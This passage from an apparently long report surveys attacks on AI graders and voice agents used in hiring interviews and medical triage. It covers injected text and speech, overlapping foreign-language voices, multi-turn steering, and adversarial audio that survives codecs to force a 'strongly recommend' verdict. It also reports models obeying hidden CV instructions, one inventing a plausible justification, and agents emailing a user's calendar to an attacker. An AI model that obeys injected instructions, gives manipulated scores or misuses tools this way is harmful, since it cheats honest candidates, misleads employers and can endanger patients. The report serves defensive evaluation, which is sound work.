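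A stronger defence uses a separate model to detect injected text before it reaches the grader. The table gives the attack success rates for three graders, first with a warning in the prompt and then with a detector called PIGuard.

| Grader | Defence | Hand-written text | Automatically revised text | Invented examples |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | Warning | 54.0% | 40.7% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | Detector | 6.3% | 3.4% | 14.8% |
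| Gemini 3 Flash | Warning | 56.3% | 18.2% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Detector | 22.2% | 17.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Warning | 3.3% | 3.6% | 40.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Detector | 0.8% | 0.5% | 15.6% |

The detector is clearly better, but the comparison overstates its advantage. Whenever it caught an attack, Li and colleagues gave the answer the score it would have received without the added text. A real exam board would have to remove the added words and grade the rest, or ask a person to do it. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker would revise them until the detector missed them.

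With the warning in place, hand-written attacks on Claude lowered the average score by 3% of the scale. A candidate who tries such an attack on a grader that recognises it may well get a lower mark than her honest answer would have earned.

### Résumés and the cost to honest applicants

The closest evidence from hiring concerns résumés. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hid text in job applicants' profiles and asked nine language models to sort the applicants into no match, potential match and strong match. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the applicant up at least one category.

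False claims about the job usually worked best. On GPT-4o mini, hidden text saying that the employer had relaxed the requirements succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 12.6% for a direct instruction to rate the applicant highly and 6.6% for hidden lists of relevant keywords. Repetition may account for part of the difference, because the false claim was a long block that repeated its message in about a dozen ways and included some direct orders, while the direct instruction was a single sentence.

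The attacks also raised the ratings of applicants whom people would have turned down. Three annotators with hiring experience judged 61 pairings of an applicant with a job, and all agreed that 19 were unsuitable. The models rejected 94.7% of these without an attack, but moved 42.2% up to a potential or strong match with one. The sample is small, partly because all three annotators chose the same category for only 20 of the 61 pairings.

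Mu and colleagues tested a one-sentence defence that told the model to reject anyone trying to cheat. In their main comparison of defences, it had almost no effect on the strongest attack, false claims about the job, which succeeded 80.9% of the time without the defence and 80.7% with it. The share of honest applicants whom the model accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7%, a drop of more than a quarter. The school graders' warnings harmed honest answers far less, perhaps because they told the model to ignore suspicious text and not to punish its author.

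More reasoning cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 mini from about 95% at its lowest reasoning setting to about 20% at a high one. In a voice agent, only the grader has time for long reasoning, which is one reason to separate it from the interviewer.

One drawback of reasoning is that it can make a successful attack harder to detect. Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, compared two versions of the model Qwen 3 30B on three invented applicants for a data science job. The weakest had a business degree and had worked only as a supermarket cashier, but his CV contained a hidden instruction to select him. Both versions obeyed. The standard version invented experience with Python, which a recruiter could have checked against the CV. The reasoning version avoided false facts and argued that a native German speaker would fit in better at a firm in Mannheim.

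When Wirth made the hidden orders more complicated, the reasoning version revealed the manipulation by writing in its recommendation that it had "reframed" a weakness. The study covered one model family and was qualitative, so it gives no rates, but it shows why a recruiter who checks only whether the agent's justification sounds sensible might approve a manipulated result.

### What changes when the attacker has to speak

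A speaker can use fewer tricks than a writer. A résumé can hide a command in white text on a white page, but anyone who plays a recording can hear a command spoken at normal volume. The Estonian sentence came with rows of angle brackets and exclamation marks, which a speaker can't reliably get into a transcript. Long attacks are also impractical to speak. Reading the 32 invented examples aloud at 150 words per minute would take about 17 minutes if each were 80 words long.

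Cascaded systems have another small advantage: the software can put a long random marker before and after the transcript of each answer. A candidate who does not know the marker cannot use it to fake the end of her answer. She can still say in plain words that her answer is over and the operator's instructions have resumed, and the model may treat what follows as instructions.

Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, tested whether injected speech could change the scores that five audio language models gave. In one task, the models rated the sound quality of a recording from 1 to 5. In another, they identified the speaker's emotion and used a table to convert it to a score. The injected speech misstated the rubric by presenting a poor or low-scoring recording as the benchmark for the top score.

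Their judgment robustness index measures how far the injection moves a weak recording towards the score of a strong one:

index = 1 − [ |W − B| ÷ max(|S − B|, 0.01) ] × (1 − p)

B is the average score of the weak recordings without the injection, W is their average with it, and S is the average score of strong recordings. The p-value, corrected for the number of comparisons, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the injection had no effect. The 0.01 prevents division by zero. An index of 1 means the injection changed nothing.

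Suppose a weak answer normally scores 2.0, a strong answer scores 4.0, the injection raises the weak answer to 3.5, and p is 0.01. The injection closes 1.5 of the 2.0 points between the two answers, or 75% of the gap. The index is 1 − 0.75 × 0.99, which is about 0.26.

This index is a useful summary, but it can make a model look much more robust only because the researchers had less data. If the same shift came from a smaller test with a p-value of 0.5, the index would be about 0.63. A fall in the score also gives the same index as an equal rise, and the pass mark doesn't affect it. In the example, the weak answer passes if the pass mark is 3.0 and fails if it is 3.8. Anyone who reports the index should also give the score shift.

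In the sound-quality task, the index ranged from 0.04 for Qwen-omni-turbo to 0.99 for Salmonn, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio at 0.33. An instruction to ignore misleading benchmarks raised Qwen-omni-turbo's index to 0.25 and GPT-4o-audio's to 0.46. In the emotion task, the same instruction lowered Qwen-omni-turbo's index from 0.56 to 0.53. The paper's text describes Phi-4 as the most robust model in the emotion task, but its table gives Phi-4 the lowest index, so the rankings for that task deserve little weight.

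Across the five models, those better at following instructions generally resisted injection less well. A model that can barely interpret an injected claim will also be unaffected by it, so Salmonn's high index may not mean it is a safer grader. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but a buyer should check that a grader that resists injection can also tell good answers from bad ones.

Hou and colleagues also typed a question about a recording and inserted a different spoken question into the audio. GPT-4o-audio resisted the spoken question in 3% of cases, or 5% with a defensive prompt, while Qwen-omni-turbo resisted it in 92%. A voice interviewer that behaves like GPT-4o-audio might follow whichever question it hears last.

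In a further test, the injected speech was a prejudiced remark about women or men, and the model had to judge whether the speaker could do a particular job well. The remark influenced some models' answers but had almost no effect on GPT-4o-audio's. The remark contains no command, and in an interview it could come from someone else in the room.

Most of the speech in these tests was synthetic, and all five models are now old. None of them was grading a person's spoken answer to an interview question.

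### A second voice under the answer

Cascaded systems often lose the second of two overlapping voices, but an audio language model may detect both. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a stranger's command overlaps with the user's request. For example, the user might ask a phone assistant for the weather while the stranger tells it to share the user's location. The stranger's commands often began with words that imitated a system notice or a change of task.

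Gemini 3 Pro followed the injected command in 69.1% of attempts, the highest average among 11 models. That figure covers ten methods, and most of them distort the sound or move it to frequencies that people cannot hear. Three methods leave it as audible speech that a bystander may not follow, and these are the closest to an attack by voice alone:

| How the second voice speaks | Gemini 3 Pro | Average of 11 models |
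|---|---:|---:|
| In a foreign language | 90.5% | 72.4% |
| In a dialect | 70.5% | 56.2% |
| At an altered speed | 78.5% | 42.3% |

The foreign-language result is worrying for assessment because a recruiter who plays the recording may hear someone talking in the background without realizing that the words concern the score. In a small experiment on a real phone, Liu and colleagues found that volunteers often noticed such a voice but did not understand it. Disguising the command as a whisper mostly failed, with an average success rate of 5.8%.

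Low attack success rates can again be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest average, at 27.0%, but it completed only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under attack, Gemini 3 Pro completed only 41% of users' requests, so a second voice can spoil an assessment even when the model does not follow its instructions.

These were phone tasks in a simulated environment, and another language model helped decide which attacks succeeded. The attacker was a third party who wanted the device to do something, and the tests did not measure any effect on a score. Still, a voice agent that interviews people faces a similar problem, because it has to respond to speech and may not know who is speaking.

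Telling the model to be careful gave limited protection. Separating the voices and checking whether they belonged to the same person worked better, cutting the average success rate of foreign-language commands from 72.4% to 29.0%. But it also blocked 35% of harmless requests when there was a small meeting in the background. Many candidates live in shared or crowded homes, where a check with that error rate would often interrupt them.

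### Steering the interviewer over several turns

Most of the experiments on graders test how one inserted piece of text or speech affects the next output. An interview lasts many turns, and the model's input at each turn includes the conversation so far.

Suppose a candidate says she helped with a project. Two answers later she calls it the project she ran, and the automated interviewer asks how she managed her team. A grader that reads the transcript may treat this question as independent confirmation that she was a manager, although the interviewer was only repeating her exaggeration. This is more likely if the grader is instructed to trust the interviewer's lines more than the candidate's. A system that stores provisional facts during the call may also have recorded her as a manager.

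The same method can change which questions the agent asks. A candidate might say that an earlier interviewer has already covered the technical part, then show mild impatience whenever the subject returns. An honest person could say any of these things, so a filter that examines one answer at a time has little to detect. A reviewer has to compare the questions the agent asked with the ones it should have asked.

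*SIM-UT* provides the best evidence that repeated pressure works, because its triage chatbots yielded to users who played down their symptoms. A comparable test of a job interviewer would keep the candidate's experience fixed, vary only the attempts to steer the interviewer, and compare the questions and final scores.

### Triage calls

Neither *SIM-UT* nor the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues tested words made to look like instructions to the system. The injection experiments on graders and phone assistants did not involve triage, so their success rates are not estimates of how often injection would work on a medical line.

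In triage, the most worrying injection is probably a false claim that lowers the patient's priority, since a caller who wants to be seen sooner can simply describe alarming symptoms. Someone might say that a nurse has already assessed the patient and found nothing urgent. This claim resembles the false rubrics that worked so well on résumés, but it may also be true, so telling the agent to ignore all such statements would discard real medical history.

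The agent can record the claim and keep asking about symptoms as if nobody had made it. If the symptoms alone would send the caller to a nurse, the claim should not prevent the transfer. This rule also protects patients whose relatives are mistaken.

### How much of this applies to a live interview

None of these experiments tested an attack on a live spoken interview in which an agent asks questions, a candidate injects words into her answers and a grader scores the result. The most recent models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3, all of which now have successors. The results for those models suggest that newer models are not automatically safe. Claude resisted plain commands well, but Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable of the 11 models to a second voice, partly because it understood speech so well.

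An attack on a real interview also has to clear several hurdles that a laboratory test leaves out. Suppose speech recognition preserves the important words 90% of the time, the grader then raises the score 40% of the time, a fifth of candidates are close enough to the pass mark for the increase to matter, and the recruiter overlooks the odd words 70% of the time. All four figures are assumptions, and the calculation treats them as independent. The chance that the attack changes the decision for a randomly chosen candidate is

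0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 ≈ 5%.

A candidate who is already close to the pass mark has about a 25% chance, which rises to 36% if nobody reads the transcript.

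## Altered audio that changes what the model hears

An answer altered with an adversarial perturbation sounds ordinary when a recruiter plays it back, unlike one containing a spoken injection. But the attacker needs software, computing time and usually white-box access to the model or a closely related one.

### How an attacker finds the change

Let x be the original recording, a list of numbers with one entry for each sample, and let d be the change, a list of the same length. The attacker tries to

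minimise L(f(x + d), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here f is the model, so f(x + d) is its output for the altered recording. The attacker chooses y, the desired output, such as a sentence in a transcript or a verdict like "recommend". The loss L measures how far the model is from producing y. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to y, so raising that probability from 1% to 50% lowers the loss from about 4.6 to 0.7. The size of the change is ‖d‖, often measured as the largest shift in any one sample, and ε is the largest size the attacker will accept.

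Random guessing would almost never find a suitable d, so the attacker uses the gradient, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each sample increased slightly. A single backward calculation through the model gives all these values. The attacker moves each sample a little in the direction that lowers the loss, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. Developers also use gradients to reduce the loss in training, but they adjust the model's weights, which the attacker leaves unchanged. With only black-box access, the attacker has to estimate useful directions by submitting many altered recordings and comparing the results.

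In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tried a single large step instead of many small ones. The loss fell at first but soon levelled off, far from the target. Speech systems behave like the simple sum described earlier only over very short distances, so the attacker has to recalculate the direction after each small step.

By repeatedly adjusting a recording, Carlini and Wagner could make Mozilla's speech recogniser, DeepSpeech, transcribe it as any sentence they chose. Earlier attacks had managed only phrases that sounded similar to the original. Carlini and Wagner tested 100 recordings with ten randomly chosen wrong transcripts each, and every attack succeeded. An attack took about an hour on a consumer graphics card, but running ten together cut this to a few minutes each. They also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech. The easiest attack was making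 it transcribe speech as silence. This helps explain why long recordings were easier to alter than short ones, since an attacker can suppress the unwanted sounds and keep those that fit the new sentence.

In a cascaded system, this kind of attack could hide an injection in the audio. The candidate would give a normal answer, but the transcript would contain an instruction to the grader that nobody said. A reviewer who only listened would miss it, and one who only read the transcript might mistake it for a recognition error. The grader might still not follow the instruction.

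### How researchers measure audibility

The commonest measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the speech with the energy of the change:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 log₁₀( Σxᵢ² ÷ Σdᵢ² ).

The speech-to-perturbation ratio is given in decibels. At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the energy of the perturbation, and at 30 decibels it has 1,000 times. Carlini and Wagner instead compared the loudest sample of each. Their perturbations peaked 31 decibels below the speech on average, or at about 3% of its peak amplitude. That is roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and someone talking in it. To make the model transcribe speech as silence, they needed a perturbation that peaked at only about 0.6% of the speech's peak amplitude.

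Neither measure says reliably what a person will notice. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking, which MP3 compression exploits to discard detail. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used the same hearing thresholds to decide where to put a perturbation. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, did this in two stages. They first found a small change that worked. Then they dropped the limit on its size and minimised

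L(f(x + d), y) + α × M,

where M is the average amount by which the perturbation rises above the masking threshold, and α sets how much weight audibility gets. They raised α whenever the attack was working and lowered it when the attack failed. All 1,000 of their attempts on Lingvo, a Google speech recogniser, produced exactly the intended sentence.

They also ran online listening tests with 80 people and excluded three who failed check questions. The listeners wore headphones and could replay the recordings. The table compares the masked perturbations with ones made by the 2018 method.

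| What listeners did | Unaltered recording | Qin and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picked the original as the more natural of two | 50% if guessing | 66% | 82% |
| Judged a recording identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Listeners could sometimes tell the masked version from the original when they heard both. A recruiter hears only one recording. The first row covers that situation, and the difference there between 19% and 23% could easily be chance. Even the noisier 2018 version might pass in an interview recorded at home, where some hiss is normal, so a candidate's change can be audible as long as it sounds like a mediocre microphone.

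Listening tests are slow, so many researchers rely on software. One standard measure, short-time objective intelligibility, estimates how easily people could understand the words, on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. Another, PESQ, estimates how good the speech sounds compared with a clean reference, with a maximum of about 4.5. Both scores can differ from what the signal-to-noise ratio suggests, as can listeners' judgments. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 20 listeners consistently preferred speech with an adversarial perturbation to speech with equally strong white noise.

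### One sound that works on any recording

The attacks so far fit one recording each. A candidate in a live interview can't compute a perturbation for an answer she has not yet given, but she could prepare a universal one, which works whatever she says. To find it, the attacker minimises the average loss over many recordings:

minimise (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ + d), yᵢ), with the same d for every xᵢ.

Researchers had built universal perturbations for speech recognition by 2019. The early ones had to line up precisely with the speech, but later ones could start at any point, including before the speaker began.

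In May 2025, Ma, Qian and colleagues applied the idea to two audio language models in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*. They used the models' weights to compute a 3.2-second clip, then played it before recordings they had not used to compute it. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which runs English exams, supported the work.

One clip made Qwen2-Audio produce no output on 99.9% of the test recordings. IBM's Granite-Speech produced none on 98.5% of recordings when it took the likeliest word at each step, but on only 46% when it compared several possible sentences. Ma and colleagues computed the Qwen2-Audio clip from English audiobooks, but it also silenced the model on at least 96% of recordings in three other English collections and on 74% of German recordings.

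Qwen2-Audio usually followed an instruction to translate English speech into French, but another clip made it transcribe the speech in English almost every time, about as accurately as if the operator had asked for a transcript. The same clip also overrode an instruction to translate into Chinese, even though the attackers had not used that instruction when they computed the clip. An exam candidate may therefore be able to override a grader's instructions without knowing exactly what they are.

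A third type of clip mainly silenced speakers of one gender. One version silenced 92% of women's recordings and 15% of men's. Another silenced 71% of men's recordings but did not silence most women's. A candidate has no use for such a clip, but an insider or supplier who could add sound to every call might use it to discriminate and make it look like a technical fault.

Ma and colleagues needed the whole model's weights, but part of the model may be enough. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, computed a universal perturbation for Qwen2-Audio using only its audio encoder, and report consistently high success in getting the outputs they chose. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) also attacks only the encoder, but has a simpler aim. It pushes the encoder's output as far as possible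 from normal so that the model fails to recognise what the user said. Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from Whisper, which anyone can download. A vendor that builds on a public encoder may therefore be open to such attacks even if it keeps its language model secret.

### Disrupting speech that the attacker cannot predict

A housemate who wants to sabotage an interview doesn't know what the candidate will say next. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (June 2026) tried to overcome this by predicting the candidate's words. Their system takes the first few seconds of speech, uses the language model Llama 3 to predict the words likely to follow, and generates a three-second perturbation from both. They measured the damage by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken.

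At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the perturbation raised the word error rate of the recogniser Wav2Vec 2.0 from 2% to 35.6%. This result assumes that the perturbation starts instantly, but the system takes about 0.6 seconds to produce one. In tests with a delay of half a second or a second, the word error rate averaged about 18%, compared with about 13% for a fixed universal perturbation, which needs no prediction.

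The role of prediction is also unclear. When Xie and colleagues replaced the forecast with the recogniser's own transcript of the upcoming words, the best result dropped from 35.6% to 23.5%. If accurate prediction caused the gain, that transcript should have helped at least as much.

The perturbations worked less well on a similar recogniser, HuBERT, and had almost no effect on a small version of Whisper. The attacker also can't choose which errors they cause. They are therefore a poor way to raise a score, but they could plausibly ruin somebody else's answer or make a triage agent miss a symptom. A candidate who reads from a script doesn't need prediction, because she already knows her next words.

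### AudioHijack

The broadest test on audio language models is of AudioHijack, the third-party attack by Chen and colleagues. The attack makes the model begin its reply with text that the attacker chose. The model then tends to continue as though it had generated that text without interference. For example, if the chosen text is the start of a command to send an email, the model may complete the command, and the software around the model may send the email.

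The attack combines three ideas. The first is to compute each perturbation over many requests, because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. Chen and colleagues used 100 requests for each perturbation and tested it on 100 others. On one model, Voxtral-Mini, perturbations computed for a single request produced the intended behaviour in only 18% to 65% of tests with new requests, depending on the behaviour. With many requests, the rate was always above 77%.

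In failed attacks, the model's attention had shifted from the altered audio to the user's request. The researchers therefore also added a penalty to the loss whenever the audio received too little attention. This raised the success rate by up to 14 percentage points on top of the gain from many requests.

Finally, AudioHijack disguises the change as room echo. It passes each short stretch of the recording through its own echo pattern, whereas an ordinary perturbation adds a faint extra sound that can resemble electronic noise. The echo patterns start from the measured echo of a real room, and the optimisation penalises large departures from it. The listener hears somebody speaking in a room with a slight echo.

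Some models convert sound into a fixed set of codes, which blocks the usual gradient calculation because a code either changes or stays the same. Chen and colleagues replaced this step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The method worked well on most of these models but poorly on SpeechGPT, where it produced the intended behaviour in 15% to 42% of tests. SpeechGPT has 1,000 audio codes, while the others have more than 16,000, so a small change in the sound is less likely to produce a useful change of code.

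Average attack success on unseen requests ranged from 79% to 96% across 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour. Five kinds were tested on all 13 models, and the sixth, misuse of software tools, was tested only on the three models that could use them. When the attack told the model to read a user's calendar and email it to the attacker, Voxtral-Mini complied in 59% of tests. It often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

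Chen and colleagues then sent altered recordings to three commercial agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral, and measured how often each agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Attacker's aim | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral-Mini | Mistral Voxtral-Small |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Say that it cannot hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
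| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are less alarming because the researchers sent only recordings that had already worked on their own computers. For the first two agents, they had also computed the perturbations on downloadable versions of the same models. Voxtral-Small is a better test of an attacker with incomplete knowledge, because it has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different language model. Success against it was much lower, though it still reached 65% for one aim.

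The evidence on audibility is weaker. For speech, AudioHijack had a signal-to-noise ratio of 29 decibels and a PESQ score of 3.16, against 22 decibels and 2.23 for the better of two ordinary methods. But Chen and colleagues compared each altered recording with a copy that already had the added echo, so these figures leave out the effect of the echo. Their claim that people would not notice the change is plausible for a home interview, where echo is common, but they did not test it with human listeners.

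The attack also needs enough audio. On Voxtral-Mini, success was at least 63% with 7.5 seconds of speech and at least 75% with ten. Most interview answers are longer than that. In 58% of tests with a ten-minute recording, altering 15 seconds made a small Google model respond that it heard nothing. Altering 30 seconds raised this to 89%. The researchers supplied all the audio as files, so these results do not show that the attack would still work on a live call.

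### Forcing a verdict from a grader

A candidate controls the audio and knows the question, but she mainly lacks the grader's instructions. She might make up for that by computing the perturbation over many invented sets of instructions. The output she wants, such as "strongly recommend", is also no longer than the sentences that Chen and colleagues forced a model to produce.

Chen and colleagues' attacks succeeded slightly more often when the target output was a structured command than when it was plain text. They suspect that developers train models too heavily to produce structured output. Many graders return their scores in the same structured format, which may also help an attacker.

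A grader's instructions may run to several pages. AudioHijack was slightly less effective when instructions exceeded about 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. A full rubric with sample answers would take up much more of the model's attention, and nobody seems to have tested how much this would affect the attack.

Studies have firmly established that altered audio can force replies from audio language models, but not that it can force scores. The closest match to a forced score is the interview-screening scenario in Roh and colleagues' work on codecs. In a cascaded system, the attacker would first have to force words into the transcript. Carlini and Wagner did this, as did Qin and colleagues, but both teams had white-box access to recognisers that are now seven or eight years old. Later research cited by Xie and colleagues found that changes aimed at a chosen transcript are unlikely to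 work on a different recogniser.

### Silencing an answer

Researchers have repeatedly shown that altered audio can make speech recognisers and audio language models miss speech entirely, though not within a complete assessment. A candidate usually gains nothing if her own answer disappears, but she might if the system drops unanswered questions from the average or offers a new session after a technical fault. The attack is more obviously useful to someone who wants another candidate to fail. On a triage line, it could remove the one symptom that would have sent the caller to a nurse. When a recording contains audible speech but the transcript is empty, operators should therefore investigate it as a fault rather than score the answer as zero.

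### Shifting a score slightly

A candidate just below the pass mark would attract less suspicion with a small increase than with a perfect score. No published experiment appears to have used altered audio to get such a small increase from a grader of spoken answers. The nearest evidence concerns software that rates how good speech sounds on a scale from 1 to 5.

Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022), in *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*, drastically changed a model's speech quality ratings with perturbations 30 decibels quieter than the speech. Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, made 30 good recordings sound much worse while keeping their ratings nearly the same. They found it considerably harder to lower the ratings without damaging the sound.

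In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) studied attacks that raise a recording's rating, as a candidate would want. Their attacker had only black-box access to the rating model and learned by trial and error from the ratings it received. They counted an attack as successful when the rating rose by more than 0.3 points and at least one independent measure, such as intelligibility, got worse. The attack succeeded on 90% of recordings with the rating model NISQA, 21% with SSL-MOS, 14% with DNSMOS and 6% with UTMOS. NISQA's ratings rose by almost a full point on average. A model's accuracy on familiar data did not predict how easily the attacker could raise its ratings.

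The attacks changed the sound only mildly, but the researchers ran no listening test. Success also depended heavily on chance. Against one version of SSL-MOS, attackers that differed only in their random starting point succeeded on 0% to 26% of recordings, so a vendor would learn very little from one failed attack.

An attacker with white-box access, who used the gradients of SSL-MOS, succeeded on nearly every recording, much more often than an attacker without it. The two success rates are not strictly comparable because the researchers measured them against different baselines.

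Some interview graders may also rate confidence or enthusiasm from the voice. Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, found that every attack they tried, white-box or black-box, significantly reduced the accuracy of the emotion recognisers they had built. Schuller (2024), in *STAA-Net*, reports perturbations that carry over from one emotion recogniser to others. These results suggest that a grader that scores tone of voice is easier to attack than one that scores only content.

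Sound quality and emotion depend directly on fine acoustic detail, whereas the content of an answer depends mostly on its words. In a cascaded system, a perturbation that doesn't change the transcript cannot affect a grader that receives only text. But it could slightly shift the probabilities that an audio language model assigns to each score, even if the model relies mainly on the words. Suppose the model gives a score of 3 a probability of 48% and a score of 4 a probability of 46%. If it reports the likelier score, moving just over one percentage point from 3 to 4 raises the result by a whole point. The same shift would not change the reported score for an answer where the model gives 3 a much higher probability than any other score.

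A candidate without access to the model's weights would have to find such a perturbation from the scores alone. Alavi and Williamson's setup implies that training each attacker takes about 128,000 scored clips, so the search would be practical only if the candidate had unlimited practice sessions.

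## Whether altered audio survives a live call

Researchers who attack audio language models usually give the model a clean audio file. In a live interview, the altered sound has to survive a codec and often a loudspeaker, a room and noise suppression. It also has to fit the candidate's answer to a question she heard only seconds earlier, and she has probably never seen the model's weights. Attackers have overcome most of these obstacles separately, but no published attack appears to have overcome all of them at once.

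A candidate who wants to get altered audio into a browser call faces fewer obstacles than a housemate who wants to interfere. Software on the candidate's laptop can feed a file into the call as if it came from the microphone, whereas the housemate has to play it through a loudspeaker in the room.

### Compression as a defence

Codecs discard the kind of detail that makes up much of a quiet perturbation, so compression looked like an easy defence. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) argued that Speex, a codec designed for speech over the internet, was better suited to this than MP3 or AAC.

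Compression still looked like a good defence in 2025. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues computed a sound that made Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen" in all ten runs. When they passed the sound through EnCodec, a neural-network codec, it stopped working at every setting except the lightest compression, where it worked in half of the runs.

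Phone networks also lose some packets of data and deliver others late, as *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) points out. That study used phone lines to attack software that tells real voices from fake ones. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) sent altered speech through a mobile network, but the attack could only make a transcript wrong, not choose the new words.

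Compression is not a complete defence. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) reports an attack that made audio language models answer harmful requests. After AAC compression at 128 kilobits per second, the attack succeeded on 65.2% of 23 requests with one version of Qwen2.5-Omni and 69.6% with another, although the attackers had not designed it to survive compression. Reducing the audio to 8,000 samples a second, the rate of a traditional phone line, weakened the attack more, lowering its success rate to between 13.0% and 43.5% across three models.

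### Putting the change where codecs keep it

In May 2026, Roh and colleagues used EnCodec, which had served as a defence, to carry out an attack. EnCodec's encoder converts each short slice of sound into 128 numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the sound from them. Roh and colleagues changed those numbers instead of the recording, then decoded them and saved the result as an ordinary audio file.

The call will use a different codec, often Opus, so they also train the change to survive that. In symbols, they

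minimise L(f(C(D(z + d))), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here z is EnCodec's numerical representation of the original recording, d is the change made to it, D is the EnCodec decoder, and C compresses and decompresses the sound with Opus. As before, f is the model, y is the target output and L is the loss. About a third of the 1,000 optimisation steps include Opus, each time at a randomly chosen bitrate, which is the amount of data the codec may use per second. Opus has no usable gradient, so the backward calculation treats Opus as leaving the sound unchanged.

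The alteration survives compression because of the frequencies it occupies. All 128 of the numbers EnCodec uses to represent sound mainly affect frequencies between about 1,800 and 2,500 hertz, with little effect above 4,000. Even a random change to them therefore stays mostly in the range that matters for understanding speech, which other codecs also preserve. The optimisation then roughly doubles the share of energy below 400 hertz, where Opus and MP3 use the most data.

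For comparison, Roh and colleagues built an attack that changed the recording directly, with the same training against Opus and the same signal-to-noise ratio (about 5.8 decibels) as the EnCodec version. On 50 banking requests to Qwen2-Audio, the EnCodec version succeeded 80% to 88% of the time at Opus bitrates of 64 kilobits per second and above. The direct version never exceeded 26% at any bitrate. The direct version put 30% of its energy above 4,000 hertz, compared with 12% for the EnCodec version. Within any one frequency band, Opus preserved the two changes about equally well.

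Roh and colleagues attribute the difference entirely to working inside EnCodec. That is a fair reading of this comparison, but training against Opus was also essential. Without it, the EnCodec version failed every time on a music task at 32 kilobits per second and below.

The AAC codec blocked the attack more effectively, cutting its success rate on the banking requests to 2%, because AAC discards more of the range that EnCodec's numbers control. However, Qwen2.5-Omni remained vulnerable after AAC compression, and Roh and colleagues did not train the attack against AAC as they had against Opus.

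### Forcing a favourable hiring verdict

The interview test used 25 recordings in English and 24 in Mandarin, all describing underqualified candidates. The model had English instructions to screen interviews. An attack counted as successful only if the model repeated the attacker's verdict word for word. That verdict was a strong recommendation to advance the candidate.

The table gives the attack success rates for three models with downloadable weights. The Opus bitrates are in kilobits per second.

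| Model and language | No compression | Opus 16 | Opus 24 | Opus 32 | Opus 64 | Opus 128 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, English | 84% | 48% | 72% | 76% | 84% | 84% |
| Qwen2-Audio, English | 92% | 4% | 20% | 32% | 88% | 88% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, English | 36% | 0% | 8% | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, Mandarin | 20.8% | 4.2% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio, Mandarin | 29.2% | 0% | 4.2% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
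| Audio Flamingo 3, Mandarin | 20.8% | 0% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 25.0% |

Opus compression at 64 kilobits per second or more did not protect Qwen2.5-Omni from the attack. The attack had the same 84% success rate after MP3 compression, which it had not been trained on. This is the most direct evidence that altered audio can force a hiring verdict, and it shows that compression is not enough as the only defence.

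The best-known figures come from fairly high bitrates, though. The internet standard for carrying Opus in calls suggests 16 to 20 kilobits per second for wideband speech and 28 to 40 for speech at the codec's full frequency range. At the tested bitrates closest to these, attack success rates ranged from 48% to 76% on Qwen2.5-Omni but only from 0% to 32% on the other two models. The higher bitrates are more relevant to recorded interviews that candidates upload as files.

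The Mandarin results are low even without compression, so the codec cannot be the main cause. Roh and colleagues suggest that the attack works better when the speech is in the same language as the model's instructions. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few recordings. For example, 20.8% is five successes out of 24.

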